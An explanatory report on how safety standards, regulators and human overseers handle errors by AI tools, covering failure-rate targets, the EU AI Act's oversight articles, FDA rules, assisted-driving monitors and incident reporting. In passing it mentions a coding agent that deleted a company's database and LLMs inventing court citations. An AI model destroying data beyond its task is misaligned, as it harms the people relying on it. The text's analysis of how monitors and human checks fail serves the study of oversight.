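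Such a lookup catches only some errors. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* summarizes an analysis in which LawDistrict sorted 3,609 errors recorded in US courts into categories. The last column gives the easiest check that could find each kind.

| Error | Share of recorded errors | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 53% | Automated lookup |
| The quotation isn't in the case | 20% | Automated text search |
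| The case doesn't say what the filing claims | 26% | Reading the case |

Software could therefore flag nearly three quarters of the recorded errors. The true share is probably lower, because fake cases are the easiest errors to find and so are overrepresented among the errors courts know about. In the second case in *Ayinde*, where someone checked every citation, only 18 of the 45 cited cases were fake, and many of the real ones did not support the argument. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests of legal AI should check whether a source supports the claim in the right jurisdiction and at the right date.

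A check is worthwhile when p > c/(qL), where p is the error rate, c is the cost of the check, q is the share of errors it catches and L is the loss from an uncaught error. Suppose that loss is $3,000. An automated lookup that costs 10 cents and catches 95% of invented cases pays for itself if the tool invents more than about one citation in 28,500. Reading a case for 15 minutes might cost $75 and catch 90% of misstatements, so it pays only if more than 2.8% of citations are misstated. The cheap lookup therefore stays worthwhile even when the tool is very reliable, and it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. A court could also run the lookup on every filing, which would make discovery of a fake nearly certain. Lawyers would then have a reason to run it first, even if the fines stayed small.

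Lawyers still have to choose which sources to read, and they can choose by how much depends on each citation. If a misstatement would cost a client $100,000, reading the source is worthwhile even when only one citation in 1,200 is wrong. But reading sources won't catch every error. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models conceded points the client didn't need to concede, and only a lawyer who knows the case will notice that.

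The pupil barrister wrote in her filing that the Housing Act required the council to house her client while it reviewed its decision. The section she cited is real, so confirming that it existed would not have revealed her mistake, but it says only that the council "may" do so. Her client's claim depended heavily on that word, and checking it would have taken a minute.

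## Safety standards that tie permitted failure rates to severity

Professional bodies tell their members to check an AI tool's output, but rarely state how often the tool may be wrong. Engineers who build aircraft, cars and chemical plants first assess how bad a failure would be, then limit how often it may happen. The permitted error probability p falls as the loss L rises, which keeps the expected harm pL under a ceiling.

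### From severity to a number

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers Ireland's *Safety Integrity Levels* gives the range of permitted failure rates for each level. The first column of figures applies to systems that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, and the second to systems that work continuously.

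| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Suppose the pressure in a tank rises too high once every ten years, and only an automatic shutdown prevents an explosion. If an explosion would probably kill someone, the company might accept one every 20,000 years. The shutdown may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which requires SIL 3. If an explosion would only cause minor injuries, the company might accept one every 500 years, and SIL 1 would be enough. The standard leaves it to companies and their regulators to decide how much risk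 is tolerable.

Aviation rules set permitted failure rates centrally. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large airplanes, sorts failures by their worst effects.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
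| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or an overloaded crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | About 1 in 1 billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough estimates that British regulators made for Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faulty systems caused a tenth of them, so they wanted fewer than one severe accident from faulty systems per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an airplane has at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided that limit equally among them, so each had to occur less than once per billion hours.

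The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole airplane. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 90 million hours in 30 years. In that time, a single kind of failure at the limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring, but 100 such kinds would cause nine accidents on average. The FAA stresses that the figures are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them isn't enough if experience suggests the failure can happen.

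The FAA also prohibits any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. It wants manufacturers to eliminate significant hidden failures where practical, and its rules for those that remain come close to a numerical limit on silent errors. If a catastrophe requires two failures and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the chance that the hidden failure is present may not exceed 1 in 1,000. Once it is present, the chance of the second failure must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.

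### When the driver counts as a safeguard

Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, engineers also consider how well a driver could cope with a failure. They rate each hazard on three scales, described in Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, which is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, runs from E0 to E4. Controllability runs from C0, where drivers can generally cope, to C3, where they mostly can't. The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. The lowest-risk combinations need only ordinary quality management.

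A steering assistant that suddenly turned the wheel at highway speed could kill people (S3), and highway driving is common (E4). For this failure, the grid in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* gives these ratings. The percentages are the standard's own guide values.

| Drivers assumed able to avoid harm | Controllability | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 90% | C3 | ASIL D |
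| 90% to 99% | C2 | ASIL C |
| More than 99% | C1 | ASIL B |
| Drivers in general | C0 | None |

Moving from D to C relaxes the target for random hardware failures from 10 per billion hours to 100. If the engineers choose C0, the standard's safety process no longer covers the hazard, even though the steering assistant and the possible crash are the same.

Controllability is close to the catch probability q, and engineers have to estimate it before anyone has driven the car for long. Suppose they assume that 99% of drivers will correct a steering fault, but after a year of smooth driving, complacency has cut the true share to 80%. The share who fail to correct it is now 20% instead of 1%, so each fault is 20 times as likely to cause harm as they assumed. Their mistaken assumption also led them to rate the assistant one level too low, at C instead of D.

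Synopsys' *What is ASIL* criticizes the ratings for relying on words such as "usually" and "likely", which engineers can interpret differently. Exposure to black ice, for example, depends on where people drive. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018) offers a method and worked examples to make ratings more consistent, but it covers only collision hazards in passenger cars' motion control systems.

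### Medical devices

ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Its guidance splits the probability into two parts, the chance that a patient is exposed to a hazard and the chance that the exposure causes harm. If software causes a patient to receive a dangerously high insulin dose once in 10,000 uses, and one such dose in 20 seriously injures the patient, the probability of serious injury is 1 in 200,000 per use. The first probability accounts for nurses' checks, because a dose that a nurse stops never reaches the patient.

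ISO 14971 sets no maximum failure rate. The manufacturer decides beforehand which combinations of probability and severity are acceptable, and has to justify the choice. If it can't estimate a probability, it must still list the possible consequences and control the risk. Under IEC 62304, the companion standard for medical software, each piece of software gets a safety class that determines how strict its development must be. Manufacturers must assume the software will fail when they assign the class, so they can't lower it by claiming that errors are rare. They can lower it by adding a safeguard outside the software, such as a pump that can't deliver more than a set dose.

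In June 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, which explains how to apply ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning. The guidance excludes devices that use LLMs or other generative AI, so a company that sells an LLM for diagnosis must work out how to apply ISO 14971 without it.

### Why machine learning fits badly

These standards distinguish random failures from systematic ones. Electrical relays fail at random as they wear out, and engineers can estimate the failure rate from the records of thousands of similar relays. A design mistake causes systematic failures, in which every copy of the product fails under the same conditions. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are systematic, and IEC 61508 specifies stricter development and testing methods at higher SILs instead of a measured rate of software faults.

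Machine learning undermines those methods too. *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a 2024 technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), explains why. In ordinary safety software, engineers write down what the program must do, connect each requirement to a risk and test it. In machine learning, training data largely replace the written requirements. Nobody can point to the part of a neural network that prevents a particular accident, and adding training data to address one risk may weaken protection against another.

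Training also favors common cases, so a model may learn them well and still miss an extreme case that matters more. Engineers can't list every input in advance, and changes too small for people to notice can sometimes greatly alter a model's output. Such failures are systematic, because they come from how the model was trained, but users still can't predict them. Conditions can also drift away from those in the training data after the system enters service.

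Backups are also less useful for AI models. If two independent devices each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. But if two copies of one model with the same failure rate make the same mistake on the same input, the chance is still 1 in 100,000. Using different models helps only as far as their mistakes differ. Testing can't show that a model meets aviation's strictest level, since the rule of three would require about 3 billion hours without a failure.

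### Hazards without a fault

A car can also be dangerous when nothing in it has broken. For example, an automatic braking system might mistake a shadow for a pedestrian and stop suddenly in traffic. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so ISO published a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards from the limits of the intended design or from foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying on the system too much and not watching the road.

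ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are dangerous and whether the developers know about them. Developers search for unknown dangerous situations, then change the design or restrict the system's use to make the known ones safe. This suits machine learning better than counting broken parts, but developers can't tell from a search how many dangerous situations remain undiscovered. The 2022 edition still provides the basic method for hazards that arise without a broken part.

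In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), which supplements the two car standards with guidance on AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard but has to review sooner.

UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles and similar products, relies on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard was first published in 2020 and is now in its third edition, from 2023. It doesn't prescribe a failure rate or a particular set of tests. A developer might claim that a delivery robot won't injure pedestrians, argue that it can stop in time whenever it detects one, and support this with braking tests and data on how often it fails to detect people. An assessor can then ask what happens at night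 or in heavy rain. The developer must also keep measuring whether the assumptions hold once the robot is in use.

A safety case can combine evidence that no single test provides, and it opens its assumptions to challenge. But the company that wants to sell the product writes the argument, so much depends on whether the assessor is independent and knows where to look for gaps. If the case relies on a person to catch errors, the developer should measure how well people catch them after months of use, not just during a trial.

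### When AI may control a safety function

TR 5469 classifies AI in safety systems by what it does and by whether engineers know how to assure its safety. At usage level A1, the AI can make decisions within a safety system automatically. At level D, it has no effect on safety because other parts of the system isolate it. On the second scale, existing safety standards fully cover Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and Class III has no known methods that reduce the risk enough. TR 5469 places deep learning models mostly in Class II or III. Class III technology may be acceptable, but only at level D, where it cannot affect the safety function.

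One way to achieve this is to have simpler, non-AI software supervise the model. For example, a model could choose the most efficient speed for a pump while an independent controller stops the pump if the pressure gets too high. The model's mistakes could then waste energy but not burst a pipe, if the controller works and its limits are right.

TR 5469 also repeats IEC 61508's order of preference for reducing risk. Engineers should first make the design inherently safe, then add protective devices, and only then give users information. An instruction to check the AI's answers falls under the last step. Many AI products sold for office work rely on such an instruction as their main protection against uncaught errors, although engineers regard it as the weakest kind.

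TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance rather than requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would add requirements for AI within safety functions, conventional safeguards around AI, and AI tools that help develop safety systems. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, engineers should use TS 22440 together with existing safety standards. According to BSI, the British standards body, it will apply to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise. Progress is slow, and a draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, which covers examples of application, was still at the committee stage, well before publication, when its comment period closed on April 10, 2026.

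### Europe's proposals for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to allow more AI in aviation without lowering safety expectations. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI. Level 0 systems gather or analyze information without affecting decisions, and Level 1 systems assist people. At Level 2, the AI acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no real-time human involvement. Developers must show that their data are representative, that the system works reliably within stated limits and that people have a realistic role in normal and abnormal conditions. The agency warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

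EASA would be more lenient with some tools that aviation companies use on the ground, which may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies their output. For example, a program might look for cracks in photographs of engine parts. If an inspector examines every part without seeing the program's result, the program's mistakes do little harm. But if the inspector sees "no crack" first, the check is no longer independent. The inspector may also become less careful after the program has been right 5,000 times, so the exemption would be safest if someone periodically tested whether inspectors still catch cracks.

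The rules are not final. EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, applying the general framework to particular areas of aviation, would follow in 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was still moving toward such area-specific requirements in September 2026.

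In June 2026, EASA also opened a ten-week consultation on new technical guidance. The draft covers more AI techniques, including reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), and begins to address Level 3.

### Standards for managing AI in general

Most companies that use a chatbot or coding agent don't fall under any of these engineering standards. They are more likely to encounter two documents published in 2023, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organization should manage AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it corrects problems. Outside auditors can certify that an organization meets its requirements. NIST's framework is voluntary and groups the work under the headings govern, map, measure and manage.

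Neither NIST's framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 sets a maximum failure rate. NIST lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate, so two hospitals could follow the same process and buy very different tools, one that gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 cases and another that does so once in a million. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a company has a system for noticing and handling errors, but not of how often its tool fails. Still, a good process can reveal that nobody has measured the failure rate, or that the people checking for errors have only 30 seconds for each output.

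### Should general-purpose AI have numerical targets?

Without a numerical target, a company can call whatever its current product achieves "acceptably safe". A target forces the company to state how much harm it will accept, shows how much testing is enough and lets buyers compare products. The Concorde figures show that a target can be useful even if it begins as a rough estimate.

The same method can be applied roughly to a chatbot. If 1% of ChatGPT's 2.6 billion daily messages in mid-2025 asked for health advice, and society would tolerate 100 serious injuries a year from the answers, the permitted rate would be about one injury in 95 million answers. If every dangerous answer caused an injury, showing that the rate was low enough would take about 285 million answers without a dangerous error. At a minute per answer, a doctor working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 2,400 years to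 grade them.

Severity-based standards are also harder to apply to general-purpose models than to airplanes. An airplane has a defined job, so engineers can work out what happens if its brakes fail. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know whether the next user will ask for a poem or a drug dose, so it can't assign a severity to an error in advance. The failure rate depends on the unit used. An agent that makes one severe error per 1,000 tasks, with 100 steps per task, makes one per 100,000 steps, and its developer could advertise the lower, per-step rate. A target for the failure rate alone could also reward a tool so reliable that people stop checking it, which might increase total harm.

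Failure-rate targets make more sense for particular uses. A hospital could limit the share of AI-suggested doses that are dangerous and still reach patients after a pharmacist's check. That share is p(1 − q), where p is the share of suggestions that are dangerous and q is the share of those that pharmacists catch, so the hospital would have to test the pharmacists as well as the tool. The developer of the underlying model could help by publishing error rates for well-defined tasks, but couldn't guarantee that the hospital would meet its target.

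For agents, a company can instead set a maximum failure rate for a safeguard. Suppose an agent tries to delete the wrong data once in 10,000 tasks, and separate software blocks every deletion unless a recent backup exists. If that software fails at most once in 1,000 attempts, independently of the agent's mistakes, the agent will destroy data beyond recovery at most once in 10 million tasks. Supporting the safeguard's failure rate takes about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure, compared with 30 million for the agent and safeguard together. But this works only for harms that a program can recognize, and a backup check can't detect a wrong diagnosis.

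## What regulators require before and during use

Regulators seldom set a maximum error rate for AI tools. Most rely on a person to catch errors, but few require evidence that the person can catch them.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most of its safety duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, as well as AI that performs a safety function in a regulated product such as a medical device. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database would not normally count as high-risk.

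The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. These duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so they vary from system to system. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can exempt police and border authorities from this rule if it would be disproportionate.

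To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that it gives the duty to the right party. Automation bias occurs at the deployer, the organization that uses the system, but the provider has the duty to make overseers aware of it. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it doesn't decide how many cases each reviewer must review in a day. Awareness may not help much anyway, since flawed advice misled even physicians trained in AI in the Pakistani trial.

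The duty is also hard to enforce, because proving over-reliance requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Suppose an employer's staff accept 98% of an AI's recommendations about job applicants. They may be approving recommendations without reading them, or the AI may be right 98% of the time. Deliberately planting errors among the recommendations would help a regulator find out which, but the Act doesn't require this. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards being prepared for the Act refer to current research on automation bias. They also ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias instead of only requiring awareness of it.

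Two other articles deal with the tool's own errors. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to reduce the risks to an acceptable level and to test the system against "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand, but the Act gives no numbers for these. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. A hospital can roughly estimate p from a declared accuracy of 99.9%, but not how severe the errors are or how many its staff will catch.

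Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a test of the people who oversee a system. Testing has to ensure that the system complies with every requirement in that part of the Act, including effective human oversight under Article 14. A strict regulator could read this as a duty to measure whether overseers notice errors. A provider could reply that it has tested the stop button and included a warning about automation bias. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it probably doesn't cover the risk that a deployer employs too few reviewers.

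Deployers have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not expressly require them to find out how many errors their overseers catch. Banks can satisfy the monitoring duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance.

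None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, for uses such as hiring and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved those dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards. The Omnibus also softened a duty that already applied, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

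The delay could last much longer for some tools. The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the deadline, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Cooley interprets this to mean that a company can keep selling new units of an old model. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the oversight rules for years.

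### Medical devices

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing AI medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements, according to Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center. But the industry association MedTech Europe reports that under the Omnibus these devices remain subject to both the AI Act and the EU's device regulations. The association hopes to change this when the EU revises the device regulations.

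The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI tools before sale. It expects manufacturers to show how well a tool performs and, if a mistake in using it could cause serious harm, to test it with users. Its 2016 guidance on these human-factors tests recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users. If none of the 15 makes a particular mistake, as many as 18% of all users could still make it. These short tests can reveal a confusing display, but they can't show how a nurse will use the tool after seeing 5,000 correct outputs.

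In 2021 the FDA, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and Health Canada published ten joint principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is to focus on the performance of the human-AI team, not just the model. That is the right thing to measure because harm depends on both p and q, but the principles aren't binding and don't set a pass mark.

AI tools change more often than most devices, so US law has allowed the FDA since 2022 to approve planned changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes each change, how it will test the new version, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can release the update without another review. The three regulators agreed on principles for such plans in 2023. However, a plan that retests only the model could miss how users respond when errors become rarer. An update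 that makes slightly fewer errors would pass that test, but it can still raise the expected harm if it leads users to stop checking, as in the earlier worked example.

Some decision-support software is exempt from FDA device rules. Under a 2016 law, software that gives health professionals recommendations isn't a medical device if it doesn't analyze medical images or signals and it lets professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated a single, specific recommendation as grounds for regulation, partly because of automation bias. In January 2026 the agency relaxed that guidance. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that offers only one recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate.

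The MHRA decides whether software is a medical device based on what it does. A program that only displays reference information generally isn't one, while a program that applies automated reasoning to a patient's data usually is.

The American exemption depends on whether a doctor can check the recommendation, not on whether doctors do so or do it well. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians read the passages an LLM cited and still often gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Under the European Commission's stricter draft guidelines of May 2026, as summarized by the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. This approach fits the evidence better, since the option to check gives little protection if people don't use it well.

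### Assisted driving

UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024 in Europe and many other countries, covers cars that steer and control their speed while the driver remains responsible. It requires these cars to monitor whether drivers are paying attention and to warn those who look away from the road for about five seconds. If a driver doesn't respond, the warnings escalate, and eventually the car must bring itself to a stop. At 75 miles an hour, a car travels 550 feet in five seconds, so a driver can miss a lot without triggering a warning. The United States has no federal rule that requires such monitoring.

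Monitoring keeps drivers' eyes on the road but doesn't always make them ready to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes. The car then approached a stationary car or a large garbage bag, which it would not avoid. Twenty-one people (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. They had received instructions about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes ahead. Many had apparently come to expect the car to deal with the obstacle.

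Drivers also learn how to pass the monitor's checks. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, published a study of 14 people who each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, they triggered 3,858 attention warnings. They usually ended a warning within a few seconds by nudging the steering wheel, which can become a habit that takes little thought. The study was small and covered only one make of car, and checks that use eye-tracking cameras are harder to pass than those that use sensors in the wheel. But better cameras wouldn't solve the whole problem, because people on the test track looked straight at the obstacle and still hit it.

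A contract reviewer could be in the same position. Software can record that the reviewer had the document open for ten minutes and scrolled to the end, but not whether they would have noticed a wrong date.

### Banks and insurers

UK financial regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to potentially serious harm. About 75% of UK financial firms were already using AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK financial regulators exposing public to 'potential serious harm'*.

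The committee asked both regulators to run stress tests of how firms would cope with a market shock caused by AI. It also wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on consumer protection and on who in a firm is accountable for AI. Clearer accountability could make the managers who decide how much to spend on checking bear more of the loss.

Third, it asked the government to bring AI and cloud companies under a regime for "critical third parties", which would let the regulators investigate them. The regime had existed for more than a year, but the government had not designated any companies. An IT professional at a UK bank told Computer Weekly that all the banks depend on two or three cloud services and a handful of AI providers.

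That dependence makes rare failures more dangerous without making them more common. Suppose each of ten banks uses a model that fails badly on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all ten banks will almost never have a model failure on the same day. If the banks share one model that fails for all of them at once, they will all have a failure on the same day about once every three years. Each bank's probability of failure is the same in both cases, so a regulator that examines the banks one at a time won't see the difference. A stress test can estimate the combined loss, which no single bank has much reason to calculate.

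In the same month as the committee's report, the FCA began a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail financial services in the long run. A review can inform guidance, but it doesn't test whether a bank could withstand a failure.

### Does mandated oversight legitimize flawed tools?

The best-known case against these rules is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies from around the world. Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argued that people can't reliably do what the policies ask. They miss the algorithm's errors and override it when it is right. Relying on them therefore creates a false sense of security and makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools. When something goes wrong, the person overseeing the tool can be blamed.

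Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute in Germany, similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is overseeing it.

Green's point is that the promise of human oversight can lead an agency to adopt a tool it would otherwise reject. Suppose a welfare agency would reject a tool that wrongly stops 2% of payments, but accepts it because staff will review each decision. If staff catch 40% of the errors, 1.2% of payments will still be wrongly stopped. Once the tool is in use, bad oversight can still be better than none, because removing a reviewer who catches 40% of errors and overturns no correct decisions would increase the harm.

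Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a more careful reply. They accept that oversight often fails and ask when it works. In their view, an overseer can reliably reduce risk only if four conditions hold:

- *Causal power.* The person can change the outcome. A stop button that doesn't work fails this condition, and so does a workplace where everyone ignores the reviewer's objections.
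- *Epistemic access.* The person knows enough to recognize the risk and what to do about it.
- *Self-control.* The person can decide to act and follow through, which includes being able to keep paying attention.
- *Fitting intentions.* The person wants to reduce the risk. Someone who has to file a report after every override may prefer to let a doubtful output pass.

Article 14 covers the first two fairly well. Sterz and colleagues point out, however, that it requires overseers to understand the system's output but doesn't mention its input. A doctor who sees only a risk score can't tell that the software has read the wrong patient's file. The Act barely addresses intentions, although its fines give companies a reason to take oversight seriously.

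Rare errors mainly threaten the overseer's self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. The Act can require a stop button, but that doesn't make the job less monotonous. Epistemic access can also erode if the AI takes over the work that kept the overseer's knowledge fresh. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, therefore proposes that overseers regularly work without the AI, as pilots practice flying without autopilot. It also recommends that rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system.

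Some evidence suggests that people can succeed. Sterz and colleagues cite *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), which studied workers who screened calls about possible child abuse with the help of a risk score. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and the workers were less likely to follow these than the correct ones. They had other information about each family and the authority to disagree, so at least two of the four conditions held. They also handled calls all day, whether or not a score was wrong, so they had less chance to get bored than someone who only watches a machine.

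Green wants agencies to show that people can oversee a tool before relying on them to do it. The four conditions from Sterz and colleagues are what an agency would have to show. They disagree mainly about who has to provide this proof, and most current rules don't require it from anyone.

| Rule | What it requires | Must anyone test whether people catch errors? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Power to intervene, understanding, awareness of automation bias | Not expressly |
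| AI Act, Article 9 | Testing for compliance, including with Article 14 | Arguably, by the provider |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competent, trained overseers with authority | Not expressly |
| FDA human-factors guidance | Safe use of the device | In part, by the manufacturer before sale |
| UN Regulation 171 | Attention to the road | No, the car checks attention but not readiness |

Testing overseers would take much less work than proving that a tool rarely fails. To show that a tool fails less than 0.1% of the time, a hospital needs about 3,000 graded outputs without an error. To show that its staff miss fewer than 10% of errors, it can plant 30 known errors in their normal work. If they catch all 30, the miss rate is below about 10% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. At one planted error per 100 outputs, the test takes 3,000 outputs, long enough for staff to get somewhat bored. The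 test measures only how well staff catch the kinds of error the hospital plants, and the hospital would have to repeat it as the tool and the staff change. But it measures the overseers directly, and a regulator could ask for the result.

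## What regulators, courts and insurers do after a failure

Planting errors tests the people who check a tool, but some real errors will still get past them. No single user sees enough of these to learn much. Suppose that once in 100,000 uses an AI tool makes a dangerous error that nobody catches, and 400 hospitals each use it 5,000 times a year. Each hospital will have such an error about once in 20 years and may reasonably take it for a freak event. Together the hospitals will have 20 a year, enough for someone who collects all the reports to find a pattern.

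That person will receive fewer than 20 reports, however. If hospitals report one error in ten, two reports will arrive each year. If hospitals report every error, two reports could also come from a tool that errs a tenth as often, or from one that errs just as often but is used a tenth as much. Estimating the error rate requires knowing both how many errors go unreported and how often people use the tool.

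### Four reporting systems

| System | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | Makers and operators of automated driving and driver-assistance systems | A crash with the system in use | Five days for the more serious crashes |
| FDA device reports | Manufacturers and hospitals | Death or serious injury and, for manufacturers, malfunctions that could cause either | Usually 30 days for manufacturers, 10 working days for hospitals |
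| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, infrastructure or fundamental rights | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for widespread infringements or infrastructure failures |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers and others, voluntarily | Any safety problem short of an accident | 10 days, to qualify for protection from penalties |

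The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, issued the first of these, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*. It uses the reports to look for common patterns in crashes and recurring problems with particular systems, either of which may point to a defect.

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody at the wheel hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, had minor injuries. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) the same day and filed the required report on January 28, according to *PE26001 Open Resume* (2026), the document that opened NHTSA's investigation.

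The order is less useful for dangerous behavior that doesn't end in a crash. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus. That coverage led NHTSA to begin investigating the next month, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 similar cases. The cars had hit nothing, so the order did not require reports. NHTSA had to infer that there were probably more incidents from Waymo's total mileage, which was over 100 million miles and growing by 2 million a week.

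Crash counts without mileage can also mislead. Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that California recorded in 2026 up to November 19, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Waymo is by far the largest robotaxi company, so this doesn't show that its competitors are safer. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that its crash rate per million miles is falling. The crash categories have also been unreliable, because companies sometimes reported driver-assistance systems as fully automated ones, and vice versa, according to NHTSA.

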